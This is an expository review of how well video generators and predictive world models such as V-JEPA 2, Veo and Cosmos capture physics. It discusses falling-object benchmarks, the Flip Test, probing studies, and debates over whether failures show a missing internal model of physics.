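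They annotated 96 videos from each of six models, 48 for each kind of clip. In the table, "released" means that the object starts to fall, and the delay is the median time before the fall begins.

| Model | Input | Released (%) | Then landed (%) | Delay (s) | Moved after impact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 1 frame | 95.8 | 93.8 | 1.73 | 85.4 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1 frame | 95.8 | 93.8 | 0.94 | 81.2 |
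| Cosmos3-Nano | 0.55 s | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.23 | 100.0 |
| PhyWorld | 0.55 s | 33.3 | 31.2 | 0.22 | 72.9 |
| MAGI-1 | 0.55 s | 2.1 | 0.0 | – | 36.2 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 0.31 s | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 27.1 |

Runway and Veo nearly always generate the fall, but they often start it late. The real objects landed about 0.2 seconds after release. If only the first generated second counts, Runway's release rate drops to 22.9% and Veo's to 54.2%. The delay may come partly from the input, since an object just let go looks the same in a single frame as one still held.

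Cosmos-Predict-2.5 and MAGI-1 make the opposite error and usually leave the scene unchanged. In the release clips, the object hasn't started to move, so they might simply be continuing its stillness. That doesn't explain the impact clips, where the input usually includes the whole fall, yet Cosmos-Predict-2.5 froze the object in 72.9% of videos and MAGI-1 in 63.8%.

MAGI-1's freezing is surprising because the model does comparatively well on Physics-IQ when it continues a video. *Improving the Physics of Video Generation with VJEPA-2 Reward Signal* (2025) reports a score of only 30.23 when it starts from one image. Arriaga Santana and colleagues used a distilled version with 4.5 billion parameters and a much shorter input, so the freezing may not be typical of MAGI-1.

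The figures for movement after impact also need careful reading. A cube can land flat and stay there, so the correct figure isn't necessarily 100%. Veo replayed the event in 17 of its 48 impact videos, releasing the object again after it had landed. If all 17 count as movement, only 22 of the 48 videos show an object that moved without being dropped a second time.

### The right duration with the wrong acceleration

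Once the object starts to fall, Veo's median fall lasts 0.21 seconds and Runway's 0.25, close to the real 0.20. But the average acceleration in the videos is 4.47 m/s² for Veo and 5.35 for Runway, about half of the correct 9.81. These results can both be true. Under gravity, an object starting from rest falls

h = ½gt² = ½ × 9.81 × 0.2² ≈ 0.20 metres

in 0.2 seconds. An object moving down at a steady 1 metre per second covers the same distance in the same time with no acceleration at all.

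Slow motion could also cause low acceleration. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) found that rescaling time brought the average gravity of many generators close to 9.81. If a video runs k times too slowly, a fall takes k times as long and gravity appears to be g/k². Veo's 4.47 would require k to be about 1.5, and its falls would then last 0.30 seconds, but they last 0.21. Slow motion alone therefore doesn't seem to explain Veo's result, though the estimates are rough because a fall this short covers only about five frames at 24 frames per second. Cosmos3-Nano has the most accurate average, 8.09, but its standard deviation is 11.94, so many of its individual falls were far from that average.

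### What people expect from one frame

Arriaga Santana and colleagues also gave 15 people the last frame of each of 20 clips, 11 ending at release and 9 at impact, with the same description of the event. Participants wrote what they expected to happen next and drew the object's path. The table gives the average share of participants whose first predicted event matched the recording or a model's video.

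| Source | After release (%) | After impact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 61 | 47 |
| Veo | 52 | 30 |
| Runway | 47 | 24 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 34 | 39 |
| MAGI-1 | 12 | 14 |
| PhyWorld | 12 | 11 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 1 | 17 |

Many people can evidently anticipate the fall from a single frame and a description, so a lack of information can't explain why a model leaves the object in the air. The 61% probably understates how well people did, because the researchers coded only the first event each person mentioned and therefore counted "it will hit the table" and "it will fall" as different predictions.

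After release, Veo's paths were a median of 0.40 object diameters from the recorded path, compared with 0.75 for people's drawings. This comparison covers only the 7 of 11 videos in which Veo's object moved enough within the measured time. It also ignores speed, so it doesn't show whether people would have placed the fall earlier than Veo did.

### Two pictures with opposite futures

A released ball always falls, so a generator could pass the release test by making every object fall. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by pairing nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a 20-centimetre cube sits near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in the first picture and 2.9 centimetres past it in the second, so the cube should stay in the first and fall in the second. Both pictures come with the same prompt, which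 names both outcomes.

The benchmark has 150 pairs of simulated pictures and 150 pairs of "real" ones, although only 59 of the 300 "real" pictures come from filmed events. Most of the others are edited photographs or synthetic stills. Each of 11 generators made one video from each picture, and two language models judged what the video showed. A pair counts as solved only if both judges find the correct outcome in both videos.

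Random guessing solves a quarter of the pairs, because it has to be right twice. More generally, if a model makes the cube fall with probability p whichever picture it receives, it solves a pair with probability

p(1 − p)

This is 25% when p is 0.5, 9% when p is 0.9, and zero when the cube always falls. A model that favours one outcome can therefore score below 25% without being less accurate than a coin flip at predicting what happens.

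The best generator, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, for an average of 18.3%. The other ten averaged between 5.7% and 14.3%. Cosmos3-Super, which came second to *StrucPhysVideo* on Physics-IQ Verified, solved 13.7%. Model size and physics-specific training made little difference.

The 25% benchmark is slightly harsh because unclear videos and disagreements between the judges count as failures. The combined published results for all 11 models show how often this happened.

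| Result | Simulated pairs | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes correct | 60 | 307 |
| Same outcome twice | 857 | 912 |
| Two different outcomes, not both correct | 42 | 55 |
| Unclear, or judges disagreed | 691 | 376 |
| Total | 1,650 | 1,650 |

The generators solved 4% of the simulated pairs and 19% of the real ones. If they had picked outcomes at random, with the same share of pairs unreadable, they would have solved about 15% and 19%. They failed mainly by drawing the same future for both pictures in a pair (second row).

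The first and third rows contain evidence in the generators' favour. A model that ignored the difference between the pictures in a pair should reverse their opposite outcomes as often as it gets them both right. The results on the simulated pairs were roughly like that, with 60 right and 42 reversed. On the real pairs the counts were 307 and 55, so the generators must have used something in the pictures that bears on the outcome. Luo and colleagues attribute the better results on real scenes to familiar visual cues, such as a cup that visibly overhangs a table. But how far a cup overhangs is part of its physical state, so using that cue is a legitimate way to predict the outcome.

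In a stricter test using simulated scenes, Luo and colleagues moved the cube in three equal steps, only the second of which took its centre of mass past the edge. Generators changed their prediction about as often on the harmless steps as on the decisive one, with differences between −7 and +7 percentage points. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in text, changed its prediction on 61% of decisive steps and 15% of harmless ones. When the researchers moved objects through 30 positions in each scene, the three video generators they tested hardly responded, even far from the tipping point. This rules out a small error in locating the edge as the explanation.

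### Drawing an outcome and inferring it

To generate the right video, a model has to locate the cube, infer that it will fall and draw the fall. Luo and colleagues separated these steps by having other systems predict the outcome without drawing it, and by telling the generators what to draw.

| Method | Real pairs solved (%) | Simulated pairs solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 generates a video | 31.3 | 5.3 |
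| Gemini 4 Argon answers in text | 87.3 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon measures the picture with code | 93.3 | – |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 generates a video after being told the outcome | 86.7 | 60.7 |

Gemini 4 Argon, a multimodal language model, scored 87.3%, which shows that the picture usually contains enough information to answer correctly. Most of its mistakes on the simulated positions were close to the tipping point, where it was right only 38% of the time. When it could write code to measure distances in the picture, it made only three errors in 480. It was also made to rebuild each scene in a physics engine, but running the simulation changed its answer in only 4 of 761 cases. The physics in these tasks is therefore easy once the measurements are right.

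In the last row, the prompt says that the cube tips over and falls, instead of naming both possibilities. Gemini Omni Flash's average rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, and every other generator improved too. On both real and simulated pairs, the gain is about 55 percentage points. That is a rough measure of what the generator loses by having to infer the outcome, while the pairs it still fails reflect trouble with drawing. (A single judge scored the second set of videos, which makes it slightly easier to pass.)

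Some of the gain could come from the wording. Prompts for video generators normally describe what happens, and one that says a cube "either stays put or tips over" may be hard for a generator to use even if it has detected the overhang. A control could state the wrong outcome, such as a safely supported cube falling. If the generator made that cube fall just as readily, the improvement would show only that the generator follows instructions.

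Luo and colleagues go further and conclude that generators fail mainly at reading the physical state from the picture. Their evidence is indirect, because the systems that succeeded by measuring were language models. A generator that is told the outcome doesn't have to measure the state or work out the physics, so the experiment can't show which of the two abilities it lacks. Giving it only the measurement, for example that the centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres past the edge, would distinguish between them.

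### Whether the world state is missing

*The Flip Test* claims in its subtitle that video world models "fail to learn the world state". Its simulated results support a narrower claim, that current generators barely use small differences in position or size when they predict from one picture. The results on real pairs are evidence against the broader claim, because when the generators predicted opposite outcomes for the two pictures in a pair, they usually matched each outcome to the correct picture.

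Generators also represent things that their videos don't show. Kneifl and colleagues, who used probes to read motion and gravity from generators' activations, found that they could read a ball's speed after a collision from Wan's activations for the frames before it, about 80% as well as from those for the later frames. This doesn't show that Wan predicted the speed, because the network had received a noisy version of the whole clip and its attention could draw on the frames after the collision. The probes therefore show that a generator can represent the state of a scene when it has been given the motion, whereas the Flip Test requires it to infer the future from a still picture. Running the same probes on the first frame of a Flip Test pair, with no later footage, would test whether the overhang is missing from the activations or is present but doesn't affect the video.

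## What a failure can and cannot show about an internal model of physics

Even if a probe found the overhang in a generator's activations, researchers would disagree about whether the generator had a model of physics, because they disagree about whether information that never affects the video counts. The same disagreement arises over hidden objects, where the evidence is better.

### From a lost ball to a missing model

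The most direct argument from failure goes like this:

1. A network with a model of physics would keep hidden objects in its predictions.
2. Video prediction models don't keep them.
3. Therefore, video prediction models have no model of physics.

Few researchers make this claim so bluntly. Lu and colleagues come close, arguing that current world models lack a persistent state core. Ma and colleagues conclude only that the models have a limited ability to separate changes in a scene from what the camera can see.

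The second premise is too broad. Cosmos doesn't lose a ball in a stationary box, and the ViT-H version of V-JEPA 2 keeps a moving ball for about a second when most of the picture is hidden. The narrower claim that both V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos lose a ball carried inside a moving box holds up, but the evidence comes from rendered scenes. Xie and Alanwar write that if a released predictor kept a hidden object in real footage, their finding would apply only to synthetic footage.

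The first premise has a different problem, because a system can know something and still fail to use it. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does with that knowledge. Fluent English speakers get lost in a sentence with too many nested clauses because they run out of working memory, which doesn't mean they don't know the grammar. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support, so they may drop things only because they have poor motor control.

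This could become an excuse for any failure unless researchers remove the suspected obstacle and test again, as they did in one of Firestone's examples. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to talk, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it much more reasonable to conclude that the competence was missing.

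V-JEPA 2's short window is one of at least three possible obstacles for the model. It may well explain some failures on the ten-second videos of IntPhys 2, but it can't explain the lost ball in the belief probe, where everything happens within a single window.

Another obstacle is unfamiliar input, because the probe normally leaves far more of the picture visible than training does. Removing this obstacle helped ViT-H with the moving ball, so part of its failure was in performance. The other two model sizes still lost the ball almost at once, so they are closer to Nim.

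The last obstacle is the loss, which rewards predicting the median, so a network's prediction can leave out a ball that is possible but unlikely. This explains a missing ball only if the network is uncertain whether the ball is there. Nothing in these scenes could make the ball disappear, so a network with object permanence should assign a probability close to 1 to the ball still being there, and the median prediction would then include it.

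### Information that the predictor leaves unused

A probe can detect from the features of V-JEPA 2's encoder whether a closed box contains a ball, but the predictor's output for the opened box rarely resembles a box with a ball in it. At first, this looks like the case of the baby who drops a toy, since one could say that the model represents where the ball is but its prediction fails to show it.

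The comparison breaks down because a baby's longer look is the baby's own behavior, whereas with V-JEPA 2 the ball appears in the output of a probe that researchers trained to find it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that many different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same features, and that a standard probe can't determine which of them the network uses. If the predictor uses none of the information about the ball, it's hard to see how that information is part of a model *for prediction*.

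This reply seems right about the released encoder and predictor together, but less clearly right about the encoder alone. Someone who replaces the released predictor with a newly trained one, as Meta did for robots with V-JEPA 2-AC, cares about what information the features make available, and on that question the ball in the box counts in the encoder's favour. So some of the dispute is about which part of the system people mean by "the model".

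Xie and Alanwar also acknowledge that how to measure permanence is a choice. The predictor's output retains a faint trace of the ball even when it looks more like an empty floor, so permanence could be judged by the trace or by what the output most resembles. They lead with what the output most resembles, because that is what anything using the prediction receives.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* makes the boldest claim of competence without performance, that video generators "know more than they show". Ghorbani objects that a diffusion model computes its estimate of the finished sample from the noisy input and the same activations that the probes read. The estimate can't contain information that those two lack, but it may well contain all the relevant information in a form that is harder to extract. A probe that does better on the activations than on the estimate therefore doesn't show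 that the model leaves information out of its estimate.

In the human movement generators that Ghorbani tested, adding a layer's activations to a well-tuned readout of the model's estimate raised R² by at most 0.01 for balance and flight. The one clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where activations from one model, MDM, raised R² by about 0.08 early in the process. This gain shrank as the estimate improved.

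The same paper weakens a second claim in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, that the information about plausibility originates in the generators. The evidence was a linear probe that did no better than chance on the compressed video, before it enters the generator. But linear probes miss some simple patterns. If an impossible event changes some number by +1 in half of the videos and by −1 in the other half, the average change is zero and a linear probe finds nothing, even though the size of the change reveals the event. Ghorbani computed the size of local changes between frames in Wan 2.1's compressed video, with no training at that step. A linear readout of the result then picked the right video in 78% of IntPhys pairs. Much of the information was therefore already in the compressed video, though the generator may still make it easier to read.

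### What retraining can prove

The opposing argument blames the training:

1. Training never rewarded the models for keeping hidden objects.
2. When training does reward it, they learn it quickly.
3. Therefore, the failure lies in the training objective and not in the model.

Lu and colleagues hold a version of this view about video generators. Xie and Alanwar defend a more careful version, that the failure isn't intrinsic to latent prediction.

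After more training with the same kind of mask that Meta used, a V-JEPA 2 model could keep track of a moving ball for over a second. It would therefore be safer to blame the training as a whole than the objective, and saying that the objective "never rewarded" this ability is too strong.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello, then fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. The networks had recovered enough of the board for their original task, in which the loss does not reward distinguishing between two boards with the same legal moves.

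A closed box with a ball in it and a closed empty box are interchangeable in the same way until someone opens them. If the training clips end before that happens, both boxes have the same visible future, and the loss gives the predictor no reason to treat them differently. (Some real clips do show boxes being opened, so this describes a weak incentive more than a missing one.)

The second premise rests mainly on the rendered boxes, where 3,000 steps of training took V-JEPA 2's predictor from almost never predicting the ball to always predicting it. One possible reading is that the predictor already had the ability and training only brought it out. Firestone leans toward this reading in a similar case. Many image networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because they rely on texture. Other researchers retrained such networks on pictures where texture was useless,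 and the networks then relied on shape. Firestone interprets this to mean that the networks could have used shape before but didn't until their environment encouraged it.

But a retrained network has different weights, so retraining shows what that kind of network can learn, not what the released network had learned. Another of Firestone's own examples supports this distinction. Firestone uses English speakers who don't understand Mandarin to illustrate a real lack of knowledge. Most of them could learn Mandarin, but learning it later wouldn't show that they had known it before.

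3,000 steps is also more training than it sounds. Xie and Alanwar used 12 clips per step in a companion run of the same length. At that rate, the predictor trained on 36,000 rendered scenes, which is closer to teaching it something new than to bringing out what it had already learned.

A better test would give the same further training to a predictor that starts from random weights and uses the same encoder. If it learned just as fast, the released predictor's original training had given it nothing useful. If it learned much more slowly, the released predictor had already learned something relevant, even though this rarely showed before the further training.

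Retraining can rule out the most pessimistic explanation, that the architecture is incapable of learning the task. Firestone gives an example of what such incapacity would look like, in which nine image networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. The results for V-JEPA 2 and the rendered boxes show no such persistent failure.

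So the two arguments conflict much less than they seem to. The released predictor can lack object permanence because its training did so little to reward learning it. The limited objective explains why the ability is missing, but doesn't show that the model secretly has it. The second argument's mistake is in the last few words of its conclusion, "and not in the model". The problem is fixable, which matters most to people who want to build a better predictor, but nobody has fixed it yet, which should matter to people who rely on the released one.

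### Predicting orbits without gravity

A success can mislead in the same way as a failure. Firestone calls this "performance without competence", and V-JEPA 2's high scores for the ball over the gap are a good example. In the most thorough study of the problem, which isn't about video, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions.

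The network predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. That score is less impressive than it looks, because planets move little between observations. A planet 20 times as far from a Sun-like star as the Earth is from the Sun moves only about 0.027 of the Earth–Sun distance in a week, so repeating its last position would give an R² above 0.99999 for weekly observations. The network was still a good predictor, because it did much better overall than a baseline that repeats the last position and could continue whole orbits accurately.

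The researchers then asked whether it had picked up Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. On five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

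One objection is that the orbits lack information needed to work out the force. A planet's acceleration is the force divided by its mass, Gm₂/r², which doesn't depend on the planet's own mass, m₁. Because the planets in these simulations don't affect each other, their masses leave practically no trace in their orbits, and even a perfect predictor of orbits couldn't infer them. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by adding two true force values from each test orbit to the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where the masses do affect the motion, and still didn't get Newton's law. Missing information therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the failure.

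Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the experiment measures what the network learns easily, which is only indirect evidence of how it had been predicting orbits. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this and call what they measure the network's inductive bias. A network that learns a force law badly might conceivably have been using something like forces already, in a form that fine-tuning did not use.

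Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to a more ordinary cause, the way position was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Tokens for neighbouring positions start out unrelated, and even after training, a linear probe could recover positions from them with an R² of only 0.86. A network can't work out distances, let alone forces, without an accurate representation of position.

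Liu and colleagues gave small transformers the planet's coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the networks received. With 100 positions, the dimensions of the planet's ellipse could be read from the network with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With two positions, the force could be read more accurately than the dimensions, with an R² of 0.999. They call the 100-position network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the two-position network Newtonian.

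A short calculation shows why two positions make such a difference. If rᵢ is the planet's position at step i, M is the star's mass and Δt is the time between steps, then approximately

rᵢ₊₁ = 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ − GM Δt² rᵢ/|rᵢ|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. To predict well, a network that receives only rᵢ and rᵢ₋₁ has to compute something equivalent to that last term. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position along it.

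The Keplerian network was also the better predictor, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. Choosing the network with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented force less accurately. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model, and speculate that only the Newtonian kind would work in situations far from its training.

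The Keplerian network still has a model of physics, since planets do move in ellipses. But it would predict poorly if something knocked the planet into a new orbit, because most of the 100 positions it uses would come from the old one. The two-position network would predict accurately again after two steps. V-JEPA also receives everything visible in a clip at once, so it can continue patterns instead of computing causes, but nobody has shown that this is why it loses track of hidden objects.

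### Knowledge in pieces

Vafa and colleagues say their networks behave as if they had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks. In the first version of their paper, Joseph and colleagues took a related view of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, favouring task-specific representations over shared physical variables. They still described the representation as sufficient for making physical predictions, and didn't think their view meant that the encoders lacked physical knowledge.

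On this view, "does it have a model of physics?" is a bad question because it assumes a single answer. The argument is that one shared model should use the same variables for different tasks, and its abilities should appear and disappear together. On the variables, Joseph and colleagues found nearly unrelated axes for direction and plausibility, but this doesn't rule out that the model uses one to compute the other.

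Retrained predictors provide better evidence. One training recipe produced a predictor that preserves a moving ball in the open but loses it in a box. Another produced a predictor that preserves the ball but stops its motion as soon as it is out of sight. A physics engine with a rule that objects persist and keep moving would have handled all these cases correctly.

People also perform unevenly. They did hardly better than guessing when an object jumped from place to place behind a screen, but nobody takes that as proof that they lack a general idea of how objects move.

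The knowledge-in-pieces view also risks explaining too much, because any mixture of successes and failures is compatible with partial knowledge. To be useful, it has to predict *which* tests a model will fail. Xie and Alanwar suggest a suitable test: running the predictor trained on rendered boxes on scenes from a different renderer. If it still finds the ball every time, it has learned something about containers rather than only about those boxes, as a failure would suggest. Cups, drawers and bags would make the test harder, and on this view the predictor should have trouble with all of them.

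### Whether watching is enough

Su and colleagues suspect the problem is video itself. Their December 2025 opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, starts from the fact that babies learn basic physics from very little experience. If the kind of footage matters more than the amount, a V-JEPA trained on what children see should do well. They compared such a model with three others on IntPhys 2.

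| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's head cameras, 472 hours | 50 |
| VideoMAE | Children's head cameras, 472 hours | 53 |
| V-JEPA | Tutorial videos, 128 hours | 54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mixed, over 1.7 million hours | 52 |
| People | – | 96 |

Neither the amount nor the kind of video made much difference. Su and colleagues therefore propose adding a record of the learner's own actions and movements, because children may learn physics partly by relating what they do to what they see.

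The table can't support much of this. The main set of IntPhys 2 has 506 pairs, so luck alone would easily move a score by two points either way, and all four models score close to chance. When every model fails a test, the results can't show which ingredient matters. The test may be too hard for networks that process a few seconds at a time, whatever they trained on.

The children's footage also covers only a small part of what they saw. Three children wore the cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. At 12 waking hours a day, a child would be awake for about 9,500 hours in that period. The recordings average under 160 hours per child, or less than 2% of that time. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is drastically smaller than what children see.

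The evidence from babies doesn't clearly favour action either. Infants of three and a half months already look longer when a screen seems to pass through a hidden object, and at that age they can't crawl and are only starting to reach for things. This makes it less likely that babies need much practice handling objects before they have such expectations. It doesn't show that watching is enough, because infants also move their eyes and heads, and they may have been born with some of these expectations.

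V-JEPA 2's predictor received no actions, yet it learned to predict that the ball would be there when the rendered box opened. At least one piece of object permanence can come from video alone, given suitable video and masks, although the same training did not improve the model's score on IntPhys 2. The case for training with actions is stronger when a model has to predict the effect of a choice, because ordinary footage never shows what would have happened if the choice had been different.

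Motamed and colleagues, who built Physics-IQ, raise the same question and leave it open. They ask whether scaling up models and data without any interaction, the usual approach in deep learning, will essentially solve physical understanding or reach a limit that a model can get past only by acting on the world.

A direct comparison would help more than further arguments about babies. Su and colleagues mention BabyView, a dataset that pairs video from children's head cameras with motion-sensor readings. Researchers could train the same network on it twice, with and without the readings, and test both versions on hidden objects. They would need a test that some models already pass, such as a ball in a stationary box, because otherwise both versions might fail and leave the question unanswered.
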